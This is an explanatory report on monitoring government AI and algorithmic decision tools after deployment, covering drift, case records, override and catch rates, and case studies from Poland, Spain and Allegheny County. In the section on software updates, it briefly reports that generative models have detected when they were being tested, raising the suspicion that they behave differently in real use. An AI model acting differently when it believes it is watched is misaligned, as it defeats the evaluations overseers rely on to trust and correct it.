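# Monitoring government AI systems after deployment: overrides, clustered errors, delays and when to pause

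## What an agency watches after an AI tool goes live

Government agencies use software to screen benefit claims, choose which tax returns to examine, suggest suspects from photographs and approve or refuse care. Post-deployment monitoring measures how such a tool performs once staff use it on real cases. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines "post-deployment" as "the period after an AI system is put into at least partial working operation" and "monitoring" as "any type of measurement", whether or not it is continuous. A clerk's monthly tally of complaints during a pilot in a single office would therefore count. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, published the paper in March 2026 as AI 800-4.

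The US tax agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Of those, 65 appear in no public list because they are too sensitive or count as research and development. The public is unlikely to notice faults in tools it has never heard of, so the agency has to check for them itself.

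Many governments have been slow to monitor AI tools after deployment. Twelve national audit offices compared their countries' readiness in EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) and found that monitoring was not a consistent part of government AI projects, and that the indicators in use mostly tracked efficiency. Efficiency measures alone are inadequate, since a tool that wrongly refuses people can still score well on speed. In Ontario, the ministry that leads on AI included tracking as the last step in its map of an AI project but had set no roles, guidelines or timelines for it, according to the Auditor General's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Medicine is not obviously ahead. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health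 tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Kinds of tool

Fixed-rule automation applies rules that officials wrote in advance, such as refusing a claim if reported income exceeds the limit. It fits the definition of an algorithm in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), "a set of rules that, if followed, will give a prescribed result". The same input always gives the same output, so a mistake in a rule repeats for every person who meets its conditions until somebody changes the rule.

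Developers produce a statistical risk score by fitting a model to past cases, rather than writing the scoring rule themselves. The model gives each new application a number that roughly reflects how closely it resembles earlier ones that officials judged ineligible or fraudulent. The agency picks a cut-off, and cases that score above it get attention. If the earlier judgments contained a systematic error, the score is likely to repeat it.

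Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, such as a summary of a claimant's file. It can answer the same request differently each time, and its errors differ from those of other kinds of AI. When Ontario bought AI scribes, which write up doctors' conversations with patients, evaluators found faults in the medical notes from most of the approved vendors' systems. These faults included incorrect information, invented content and omissions, according to the Auditor General of Ontario.

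Whether fixed rules count as AI depends on the definition. The Ontario auditors include systems that work from "rules, algorithms or learned patterns". The definition that Australia and many other governments take from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs, which a plain income test arguably doesn't do. Monitoring still has to cover all three kinds of tool, because losing food aid by mistake harms a family just as much when the mistake came from a simple rule, and several of the best-documented failures in government involved simple rules.

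### Wrong flags and missed cases

The running example is an invented benefits office that receives 10,000 applications a month. Its AI tool flags 2,000 as likely ineligible and clears the other 8,000. Staff make every final decision.

The tool can make two kinds of error. A wrong flag, or false positive, marks a person as ineligible, risky or a match when they are not. A missed case, or false negative, is a person the tool should have marked but did not. At the benefits office, all wrong flags are among the 2,000 flagged applications and all missed cases are among the 8,000 others, so a manager who reviews only flagged applications will learn nothing about missed cases. If the tool uses a risk score, the office can lower the cut-off for flagging, which will generally produce fewer missed cases but more wrong flags.

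Wrong flags and missed cases affect different people. An eligible applicant who is wrongly flagged may be refused, or face weeks of extra checks even if the caseworker eventually recognizes the mistake. A missed case costs public money, and may later cost the recipient too if the office asks for the money back. When a tool looks for patients who need care, a patient it misses goes without help. Because a single accuracy figure adds both errors together, it is a poor guide to harm.

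Both definitions depend on knowing the right answer, but often the only answer on file is an earlier official's decision. The Digital Transformation Agency adopts the international standards definition of "ground truth", which includes a caution that the label on an item of data need not match the facts. For example, "ineligible" in an old case file records an official's decision, which may have been wrong.

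Even when staff decide every case, someone has to look across cases and have the authority to act on what they find. A caseworker who corrects one wrong flag cannot tell from that file that the tool has been wrong about self-employed applicants all month. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies aggregate results and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

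### Why tests before release are not enough

Before launch, developers can test a tool on old cases with known answers. The results hold for those cases, that version of the software and the test conditions, all of which change once the tool is in use.

Drift is a change over time in the cases a tool sees, or in how those cases relate to the right answer, that alters the tool's accuracy. Dolin and colleagues distinguish several patterns of drift, which are easier to tell apart with some notation. If *x* is what the tool reads in an application and *y* is the right answer, the mix of cases the office faces is p(*x*, *y*) = p(*y* | *x*) × p(*x*), where p(*x*) is how common each sort of application is and p(*y* | *x*) is how often each answer is right for that sort.

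- In covariate shift, p(*x*) changes and p(*y* | *x*) does not. A factory closes, and the office sees many applicants with severance pay, a group that was rare in the old data.
- In concept drift, p(*y* | *x*) changes while p(*x*) stays the same. The legislature raises the income limit, and an application that was rightly refused last year is now valid. A fixed-rule tool suffers from this as much as a statistical one if nobody updates the rule.
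- In label shift, the overall share of eligible applicants changes, while eligible and ineligible applicants each look as they did before. In a recession, say, more of those who apply qualify. The tool errs on eligible people at the same rate as ever, yet a larger share of its flags are now wrong, because there are more eligible people to err on.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives an example from government, where a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims may do badly on claims that involve long COVID.

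Covariate shift shows up in the applications themselves, but concept drift may not. Lukats and colleagues (2024), whose benchmark *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) draws on, found that detectors without access to true outcomes cannot pick up concept drift unless the inputs also shift. The same paper describes the opposite problem, which Eck and colleagues (2022) met with deployed supply-chain models, where every statistical test for a shift was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice. Dolin and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the data changed and whether performance fell by more than a tolerance set in advance. If M is a measure such as accuracy and τ is the tolerance, performance has fallen too far when M(before) − M(after) > τ. Checking this requires correct answers for recent cases, which they describe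 as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Even with those answers, a steady average can hide a decline for one group.

An agency can start using a tool for a new purpose without changing the tool itself. An office might buy a scoring tool to decide which files to open first, and a year later treat a high score as grounds for refusal. Tests of the tool for its original purpose would not cover this new use.

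Software updates are a particular problem with generative AI, because the agency often rents the model from a provider who keeps revising it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model version, a reworded prompt or changed reference documents can alter the model's behaviour with no visible change in the agency's own code. Australia's standard tells agencies to understand what automatic model updates would do in live use, and whether the updates can be switched off. Rao and colleagues also note cases where generative models detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

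An agency also watches how staff and applicants respond to the tool. A participant in one of NIST's workshops used the term "interpretive drift" for how users change their behaviour after working with a system. A caseworker who reads every flagged file closely in the first month may only skim them by the tenth, especially if most flags have turned out right. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias, and testing the software alone cannot reveal it. Applicants also adapt, for instance by learning which wording triggers a flag.

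An agency that does not look for such changes will still learn of some through lawsuits. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that consistent monitoring would be cheaper and less harmful, because an agency that relies on lawsuits checks only after someone has been harmed and sues.

### Six categories, and an immature field

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The examples from the benefits office are additions.

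- Functionality monitoring measures whether the system continues to work as intended, for example whether its flags are still right.
- Operational monitoring measures whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, including the wage records that feed the tool.
- Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact, such as whether caseworkers understand a flag and feel free to reject it.
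- Security monitoring measures where the system is open to attack or misuse.
- Compliance monitoring measures whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines, which in some places include a duty to monitor.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring measures wide downstream effects, for instance whether eligible families have stopped applying.

The categories came out of three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They organise the subject but don't settle how to monitor each part of it. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as nascent, and one participant remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Their evidence consists of practitioners' remarks recorded in notes, so it shows what people find difficult more reliably than how common each difficulty is. They wrote mainly with generative AI in mind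 but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds.

Two of the gaps they identified bear directly on the benefits office. First, participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. An office that never measured its errors before the tool arrived will struggle to tell whether the tool made things better or worse. Second, human factors, which include what staff do with a tool's recommendations, covered a wider range of unsolved problems than the other categories. They also made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the published literature, which the authors saw as a possible sign of neglect.

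### What the record of a case must hold

An office can calculate most of the useful measures with simple arithmetic, but only if it stored, for each case, the tool's recommendation, the staff decision, what happened to the resident, and any later correction.

Suppose the tool flags a woman's application, a caseworker refuses it, she goes without the benefit, and an appeal officer later reverses the refusal. An analyst needs a record of all four events to see that staff accepted a wrong flag, what harm followed and how it was repaired.

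| Missing entry | What the office can no longer measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's recommendation | Wrong flags and missed cases; the override rate (staff decisions that differ from the tool's recommendation, divided by the recommendations staff could have overridden) | Nobody can tell whether the caseworker followed the tool or departed from it |
| The staff decision | The override rate; the catch rate (the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that staff override) | A stopped payment may reflect a caseworker's judgment or a clerical failure |
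| What happened to the resident | Delays; procedural denials (refusals for missing paperwork or a missed step) | An approval on file does not prove that money arrived, or when |
| Any later correction | The overturn rate (the share of appealed decisions that are reversed); the catch rate, unless the office pays for a fresh review | The tool and the caseworker may agree and both be wrong |

The office needs to store the tool's recommendation separately from the final decision. If the software overwrites the recommendation with the decision, every override disappears from the record, and the tool will seem to have always agreed with staff. The office also needs to record which version of the tool made each recommendation, or it cannot connect a jump in errors with an update. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, the part of the Australian standard that covers audits, suggests logging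 the system version, who changed the system, on what authority and why.

The correction entry needs the most care. It will be blank in most files, and a blank can mean either that a reviewer upheld the decision or that nobody checked it. An office that records both as "no error" will count every unchecked case as a success, so it should record "checked and upheld" separately from "never checked".

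Even a complete set of records for all 10,000 applications would leave out people who give up halfway through the online form, or who don't apply because a neighbour told them it was hopeless. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, on monitoring after launch, advises agencies to look for this kind of missing data, for example by checking whether certain demographic groups are not using the system.

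## What an override rate can and cannot show

The override rate is the number of staff overrides divided by the number of recommendations staff could have overridden. A manager can calculate it from the case records every month without waiting for appeals or paying for reviews, but it is harder to interpret.

### Deciding what counts

The denominator of an override rate includes only cases that staff could have overridden. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets the rules for VioGén, the Spanish police tool that estimates how likely a woman who has suffered gender violence is to be attacked again. It distinguishes "actuarial" tools, whose risk level professionals may not change, from "semi-actuarial" ones, whose risk level they may change. An actuarial tool has no override rate, because the denominator is zero. Likewise, if the benefits office's software closed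 some applications before any caseworker saw them, counting those as accepted would lower the rate even though no caseworker had agreed to close them.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard record of how experts respond to AI. It logs an override when the expert explicitly contests the recommendation through the interface. This is easy to automate, but it misses cases where a caseworker closes the recommendation and approves the application anyway. Comparing the stored recommendation with the stored decision catches both kinds of override.

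That still leaves some awkward cases, and an office should settle them before it starts counting.

**Partial changes.** A caseworker may grant part of a claim that the tool flagged, or a police officer may raise a woman's risk level from medium to high. The simplest rule is to count any change of category as one override and record its size and direction. The rate then depends partly on how many categories there are. Spain abolished VioGén's lowest level, "not appreciated", in 2025, so officers can no longer move a case between that level and "low". Rates from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

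When a caseworker decides a case without opening the recommendation, the office can still count the case as an override if the decision differs from the recommendation, and as a non-override if it matches. It should also record that the caseworker didn't open the recommendation, because a match may be a coincidence and doesn't show that the caseworker agreed. Undecided cases should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the override rate.

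When supervisors review caseworkers' decisions, the override rate depends on whose decisions are counted. If a caseworker accepts a flag and a supervisor then approves the application, the office has overridden the tool but the caseworker has not. If the caseworker overrides the tool and the supervisor restores its recommendation, the final decision shows no override, even though a manager would want to know about the disagreement. Offices should store each step and calculate separate rates for caseworkers' first decisions and for final decisions.

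Some overrides result from new evidence. For example, the tool flags an application for a missing payslip, the applicant sends one, and the caseworker approves the application. This counts as an override because the decision differs from the recommendation, but it was the applicant who fixed the problem. Such cases need their own code so that the office can report the override rate with and without them.

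Overrides are harder to count when the tool runs more than once on the same case. Spanish officers complete the VioGén form as many times as necessary before they send the police report to the court, and the last version is definitive, so it makes sense to compare the last score with the officer's final level. In an example from Tempest-Walters, however, an AI recommends rejecting a mortgage, the expert contests this and adds context, and the AI changes its recommendation to conditional approval, which the expert adopts. Comparing the last recommendation with the final decision would miss this override, because the two match. A rule that works for both examples is to compare the final decision with the last recommendation the tool made before a member of staff contested it.

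### How the denominator changes the figure

Suppose that in one month staff at the benefits office reverse 100 of the 2,000 flags and 40 of the 8,000 clearances. Three override rates are now available:

- 100 / 2,000 = 5% of flags
- 40 / 8,000 = 0.5% of clearances
- 140 / 10,000 = 1.4% of all recommendations

All three are correct. The combined rate mostly reflects the clearances, because there are four times as many clearances as flags. It can also change when staff behave as before. If the office lowers the tool's cut-off so that it flags 4,000 applications, and staff still reverse 5% of flags and 0.5% of clearances, they will make 200 + 30 = 230 overrides and the combined rate will rise to 2.3%.

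Counting workers instead of recommendations gives a very different impression again. In Poland, where job centres used a tool to sort unemployed people into three groups, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a result at least once, but they had changed only 0.58% of results. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites both figures from a 2015 ministry document. The figures are compatible because counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two people. A ministry could quote the first figure to show that staff used their discretion, and a critic could quote the second to dispute it.

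### One equation with three unknowns

Take recommendations of a single kind, such as flags. Let *w* be the share of them that are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that staff override. Let *f* be the false-override rate, the share of right recommendations that staff override. Out of *N* recommendations, *Nw* are wrong and staff override *Nwc* of these. The other *N*(1 − *w*) are right and staff override *N*(1 − *w*)*f* of them. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the override rate *R*:

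*R* = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*

In words, the override rate equals the share wrong times the catch rate, plus the share right times the false-override rate. The office observes only *R*. Very different offices can therefore report the same 5% of flags overridden:

| | Poor tool, inattentive staff | Good tool, attentive staff | Poor tool, staff who override at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
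| Wrong flags | 300 | 80 | 300 |
| Wrong flags overridden | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 27% | 100% | 5% |
| False overrides | 20 | 20 | 85 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong flags that stand | 220 | 0 | 285 |

In the first office, 220 eligible people lose a benefit or face a needless investigation in a single month, compared with none in the second. The third column is perhaps the most worrying, because staff who override one flag in twenty at random will produce a 5% override rate however good or bad the tool is. The rate alone therefore cannot show whether the tool is working well or staff are not checking its flags carefully.

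It does set a limit, though. Staff cannot have caught more wrong flags than the total number they overrode, so *wc* can be no larger than *R*, and the catch rate can be no larger than *R*/*w*. If the office learns from an independent check that 15% of flags are wrong, a 5% override rate means that staff caught at most a third of them. A low rate is thus fairly strong evidence against human review as a safeguard, provided that somebody has measured the tool's errors separately. (How to do so when most cases are never checked is a problem of its own.)

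If a tool has more than two categories, an officer may rightly reject a "low" rating but choose "medium" when the right answer was "high". The identity still holds, but the catch rate then counts all the errors that staff noticed, including any they replaced with another wrong rating.

### What else moves the rate

The catch rate and the false-override rate describe what staff do, which depends on more than whether they agree with the tool. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection works only if people can identify the errors and have an effective way to intervene. The catch rate falls if either is missing.

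Paperwork is the simplest example. Suppose a caseworker can accept a flag with one click but must spend ten minutes writing a justification to reject it. Justifying the 100 overrides a month then takes about 17 hours. If caseworkers respond by overriding half as often, the rate drops to 2.5%, and a manager who sees only the rate might conclude that the tool has improved. There is a good case for requiring written reasons, which help an analyst find out what the tool gets wrong and may discourage careless overrides. The problem is requiring them only for rejections. An office could also ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing with the tool takes a little more effort.

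Staff who expect to be blamed also have a reason to accept recommendations they doubt. A caseworker who wrongly overrides a flag is solely responsible for the mistake, while one who follows the tool can blame the tool. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight, and argues that such policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability for a tool's harms to frontline staff.

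Time pressure also lowers the override rate, because a caseworker needs to read the file before disagreeing but can agree without reading it. Some agencies limit overrides by rule, for instance to exceptional circumstances, so a low rate there may show only that staff followed the rule.

### Poland: 0.58% of results changed

The Polish tool, in use from 2014 to 2019, combined nearly all of these pressures. It was a fixed scoring rule, with no machine learning, that assigned points to the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from the job centre's database, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The total put each person in one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Roughly a third of unemployed people fell into profile III and lost access to the regular programmes.

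Counsellors could change the profile on screen, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that they had to type a justification, and that the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these changes. Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), a chapter by the Polish digital rights group that campaigned against the tool, describes overrides as permitted only in exceptional circumstances. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of how the system ended, attributes counsellors' reluctance to override mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

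The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, which gave the counsellor about 20 seconds for each question they had to fill in. In 2015, most interviews took four minutes or less. With so little time, counsellors probably skipped some questions, which would have left them little basis for disagreeing with the result.

A low override rate cannot be read as approval of a tool. Counsellors in Polish job centres let more than 99% of the profiling tool's results stand. Yet in an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should be changed.

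The 0.58% also leaves out disagreement that never reached the override screen. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor described choosing "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), describes staff who worked around the algorithm without overtly correcting it. If a counsellor adjusts the answers until the tool produces the profile she wants, the log will record perfect agreement. To detect this, an agency would need to keep every version of the answers and look for edits made just before the score changed.

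These workarounds did not always help the unemployed person, and presumably the official overrides did not either. According to training materials, counsellors could change a profile when a person's attitude seemed not to match their answers. This option existed partly because the ministry worried that people would lie to get more help.

The 0.58% figure does not show how many profiles were wrong. But if even 5% were, the limit derived above means that counsellors used the override to correct at most 0.58/5, or about 12%, of the wrong profiles. Workarounds may have corrected others or added new errors.

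The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, but not because of its override rate. Poland's Constitutional Court had ruled against it in 2018 because the government, rather than an act of parliament, had determined what data the tool could use.

### Spain: a 95% figure from before the redesign

VioGén has been running since July 2007. Police officers fill in a form about the violence, the suspect and the victim, and the system returns a level of risk. Spain's Ministerio del Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes it as an actuarial model that combines expert knowledge with statistics. According to the 2025 protocol, the system has no machine learning and its cut-offs do not change as it operates.

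Critics often say that officers leave VioGén's score unchanged 95% of the time. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, attributes this figure to an audit by Eticas, a group that examines algorithms from outside, and treats it as a sign that human oversight has become a formality. But Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) took the figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona. It cannot show how often officers change the score today, because it is more than a decade old and the ministry has revised the system several times since.

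Even for its own time, the 95% figure is hard to interpret. It implies an override rate of about 5%, almost nine times Poland's, but that ratio does not measure differences in officers' attentiveness or the tools' accuracy. Sanz Gallardo gives several reasons why officers might accept the score, including workload, the need for standard procedures, and anchoring, in which the first value a person sees influences how they interpret later information. The level is also tied to a set of police measures, some of them compulsory, so an officer who raises it commits colleagues to more protection work. These explanations are plausible, but the 95% figure cannot confirm them, because a highly accurate tool could produce the same number.

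Sanz Gallardo also cites data published by *The New York Times*, according to which 55 of 247 women killed after a police evaluation had a rating of low or negligible risk. This is a serious finding about the ratings, but it does not show whether officers in those 55 cases accepted the tool's low score or changed the score themselves. Only a record of both the tool's score and any change by the officer would show that.

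The current protocol, which took effect on 30 June 2025, gives officers fairly wide discretion on paper. The officer takes the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, can change the result when other information supports a change, and can add observations. The protocol also tells officers to check facts with several sources and to mark as few indicators as possible "not known". As in Poland, much of the human judgment goes into filling in the form, before any score exists, so an override rate does not measure it. VioGén remains in use, and in May 2026 Spain's official gazette described it as a basic instrument for assessing the risk of new attacks (BOE, 2026).

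Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports a similar figure for RisCanvi, a tool that assesses the risk posed by prison inmates. It found that staff change the tool's results in less than 5% of cases, and it treats this as a lack of human intervention. That may well be right, but the case against RisCanvi's oversight also depends on the audit's finding that the tool is unreliable, which makes a low override rate more troubling.

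### What breakdowns add

An office can learn more by splitting the rate up.

**By worker.** Suppose that 20 caseworkers each handle 100 flags a month and together override 5% of them. If one caseworker makes 60 of those 100 overrides, the other 19 override only about 2% of their flags, so the 5% average is far from everyone's actual rate. The unusual caseworker might be careless, or might be the only person reading the files. With a true rate of 5%, a caseworker with 100 flags will make five overrides on average, and anything from one to nine is unremarkable. A month with none has a chance of about 0.6%, so several such months in a row would justify a conversation. At Poland's rate, comparing workers reveals little, since about a quarter of counsellors with 234 cases would make no changes through chance alone. Comparisons are also fairer if the office assigns cases at random.

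A national average override rate can hide differences between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer made the final decision in many parts of Poland, while in others its result was one part of a broader diagnosis. Rates may differ between offices because of management, or because the tool performs worse on the cases that one office receives.

Separate override rates for flags and clearances can show which of the tool's two errors staff are looking for. Staff at the benefits office reverse flags ten times as often as clearances. This may be because flags are wrong more often, or because nobody opens the files of people the tool has cleared. For a tool with several levels, the office should count upward and downward changes separately and note which changes leave the person with less help.

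**By month.** A trend in the override rate is informative only alongside a record of what else changed. If the override rate for flags at the first office in the table falls from 5% to 3%, its staff may have grown tired and now catch 40 of the 300 wrong flags instead of 80. Or the developers may have halved the number of wrong flags to 150, and staff still catch the same share, which is also about 40. The monthly chart looks the same in both cases, although the first is a failure and the second an improvement. If the fall began in the week when the office introduced a compulsory reasons box, the extra paperwork is the more likely cause.

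No breakdown reveals the share of recommendations that are wrong. What breakdowns can do is suggest where an office should send its reviewers first.

### Is there a healthy range?

The identity gives a reason to doubt that investigating only when the override rate leaves a fixed range, say 5% to 15%, could suit all tools. Perfect staff catch every wrong recommendation and never override a right one, so *c* = 1 and *f* = 0, and the ideal override rate is *w*, the share of recommendations that are wrong. For a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, perfect staff would fall below the range. For a tool that is wrong 40% of the time, staff who caught only a quarter of the errors and overrode no right recommendations would have an override rate of 10%, well within the range, while 30% of all the tool's recommendations were wrong and uncorrected.

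Recommending a general range for override rates would require evidence that compared them with independently measured errors across many tools. The Polish, Spanish and RisCanvi figures don't provide this evidence because none comes with a measured share of wrong recommendations. Green found that policymakers who call for human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works, and proposes that agencies should have to produce such evidence before they adopt a tool. It seems reasonable to require evidence from anyone who recommends a percentage, too. A target could also do harm, since staff can meet it by overriding a few cases at random.

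An office that has measured how often its tool is wrong can calculate the override rate to expect. Suppose 15% of flags are wrong, and the office wants staff to override at least 80% of those and no more than 1% of the correct ones. The expected rate is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 13%. An actual rate of 5% would be a clear warning. A rate of 13% would be consistent with the goal but would not prove that staff had met it, because they might be overriding correct flags and missing wrong ones.

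## Do staff override the right cases?

Much of the evidence on whether staff override the right recommendations comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical risk score for reports of possible child neglect. For each report, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. The tool uses county records about the people named in the report to produce a score from 1 to 20. In the original version, one model predicted whether someone would report the child again, and another predicted whether the child would go into foster care. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

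If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval, and doing so was clearly an override. Lower scores came with no formal recommendation, so researchers have to infer whether a decision went against the tool.

### A fault that created a natural experiment

From the launch until the end of 2017, some of the scores workers saw were wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros for families that did have records. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it to test whether workers followed wrong scores. The study compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated from the correct records.

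Running this as a planned trial would be unethical because it would mean showing workers false scores about real children. The fault made the comparison possible by giving some reports the same score on screen but different corrected scores. If workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often. De-Arteaga and colleagues analyzed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding reports that had no score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation.

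Workers did not follow the tool blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher and around 30% of the rest. When the corrected score called for the mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, an override rate of 34%. Among reports that carried the label by mistake, they investigated 57%, a catch rate of 43%. The false-override rate must have been below 34%, because the overall override rate is an average of the catch rate and the false-override rate. Staff could therefore tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent. What the caller said may have justified some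 of the investigations of wrongly labelled reports.

Automation bias can lead to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. Allegheny's workers avoided many omission errors but fewer commission errors. They also showed little of the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore even good advice from a tool they have seen make mistakes. After the launch, they investigated 71% of reports whose corrected score qualified them for the mandatory label, up from 58% before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

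Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Polish job counsellors, who had about five minutes per interview, worked under much worse conditions than Allegheny's call workers. The call workers could see a family's correct history in the county's data system even when the score had missed it, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

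*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse, but if staff are good at catching the tool's errors in its first year, that may not last as experienced staff leave.

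One of the natural experiment's two main weaknesses is that the fault did not affect families at random. It removed records from the calculation, so families whose scores were too low probably had more in their files than other families with the same displayed score. Workers who read the files would have investigated these families more often without noticing that the score was wrong, which still protects children but is not quite the same as detecting an error.

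Second, a score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the tool's own corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what investigators found. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgment about whom to investigate. The comparison leaves out the families they chose not to investigate, because nobody visited them.

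### Racial gaps, and what to compare them with

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny if the tool had decided alone. They compared workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The rule would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

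The county then told the researchers that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis, and supplied a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with these results:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
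|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held in the second analysis, but the accuracy comparison reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers with the tool (51.0% against 46.5%). In the second, it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analyses can establish which is more accurate. An agency should be wary of any claim about whether staff or a tool decide better if the claim depends on which records the analyst excluded.

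A deeper problem was that the accuracy measure depended partly on the decisions it was used to evaluate. It counted an investigation as correct if the child was placed in foster care within two years or reported again within two months. But an investigation can itself lead to foster care, and may prevent another report. When the workers and the hypothetical rule disagreed about a child, nobody knows what would have happened under the other decision.

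Interviews suggested that call workers and supervisors disagreed with the tool because they weighed the whole report, including what the caller had just said, and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, gives the example of a worker who considered a ten-year-old prison record irrelevant to a family's present situation. Such judgments could narrow the racial gap even if workers were not aiming for racial balance.

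Critics object mainly to the comparison. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call it "purely theoretical" because the county never designed the tool to work without people. Two of the three helped develop the tool, but that doesn't affect whether their point is right. *Big Data Can Save Kids*, an opinion piece in City Journal, also calls the comparison strange.

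Cheng and colleagues anticipated this, acknowledging that the county does not let the tool decide alone but noting fears that a future government might let it do so to save money. An investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center reports a similar worry that other child welfare systems might adopt such tools with little or no human involvement. The comparison can help a county decide whether to remove the staff, but it cannot show whether introducing the tool was a good idea.

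Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 partly because the hypothetical rule would then investigate about as many children as workers did. But in the corrected data, the rule would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children, while workers investigated about 47%. Some of the difference in gaps may therefore come from the rule investigating more children overall. In the original data, workers had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off from 10 upwards, although 15 produced nearly the largest difference between Black and white children.

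Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the launch, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved white children but no Black children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward. Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a much smaller change, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, but they cover fewer years and count children instead of reports.

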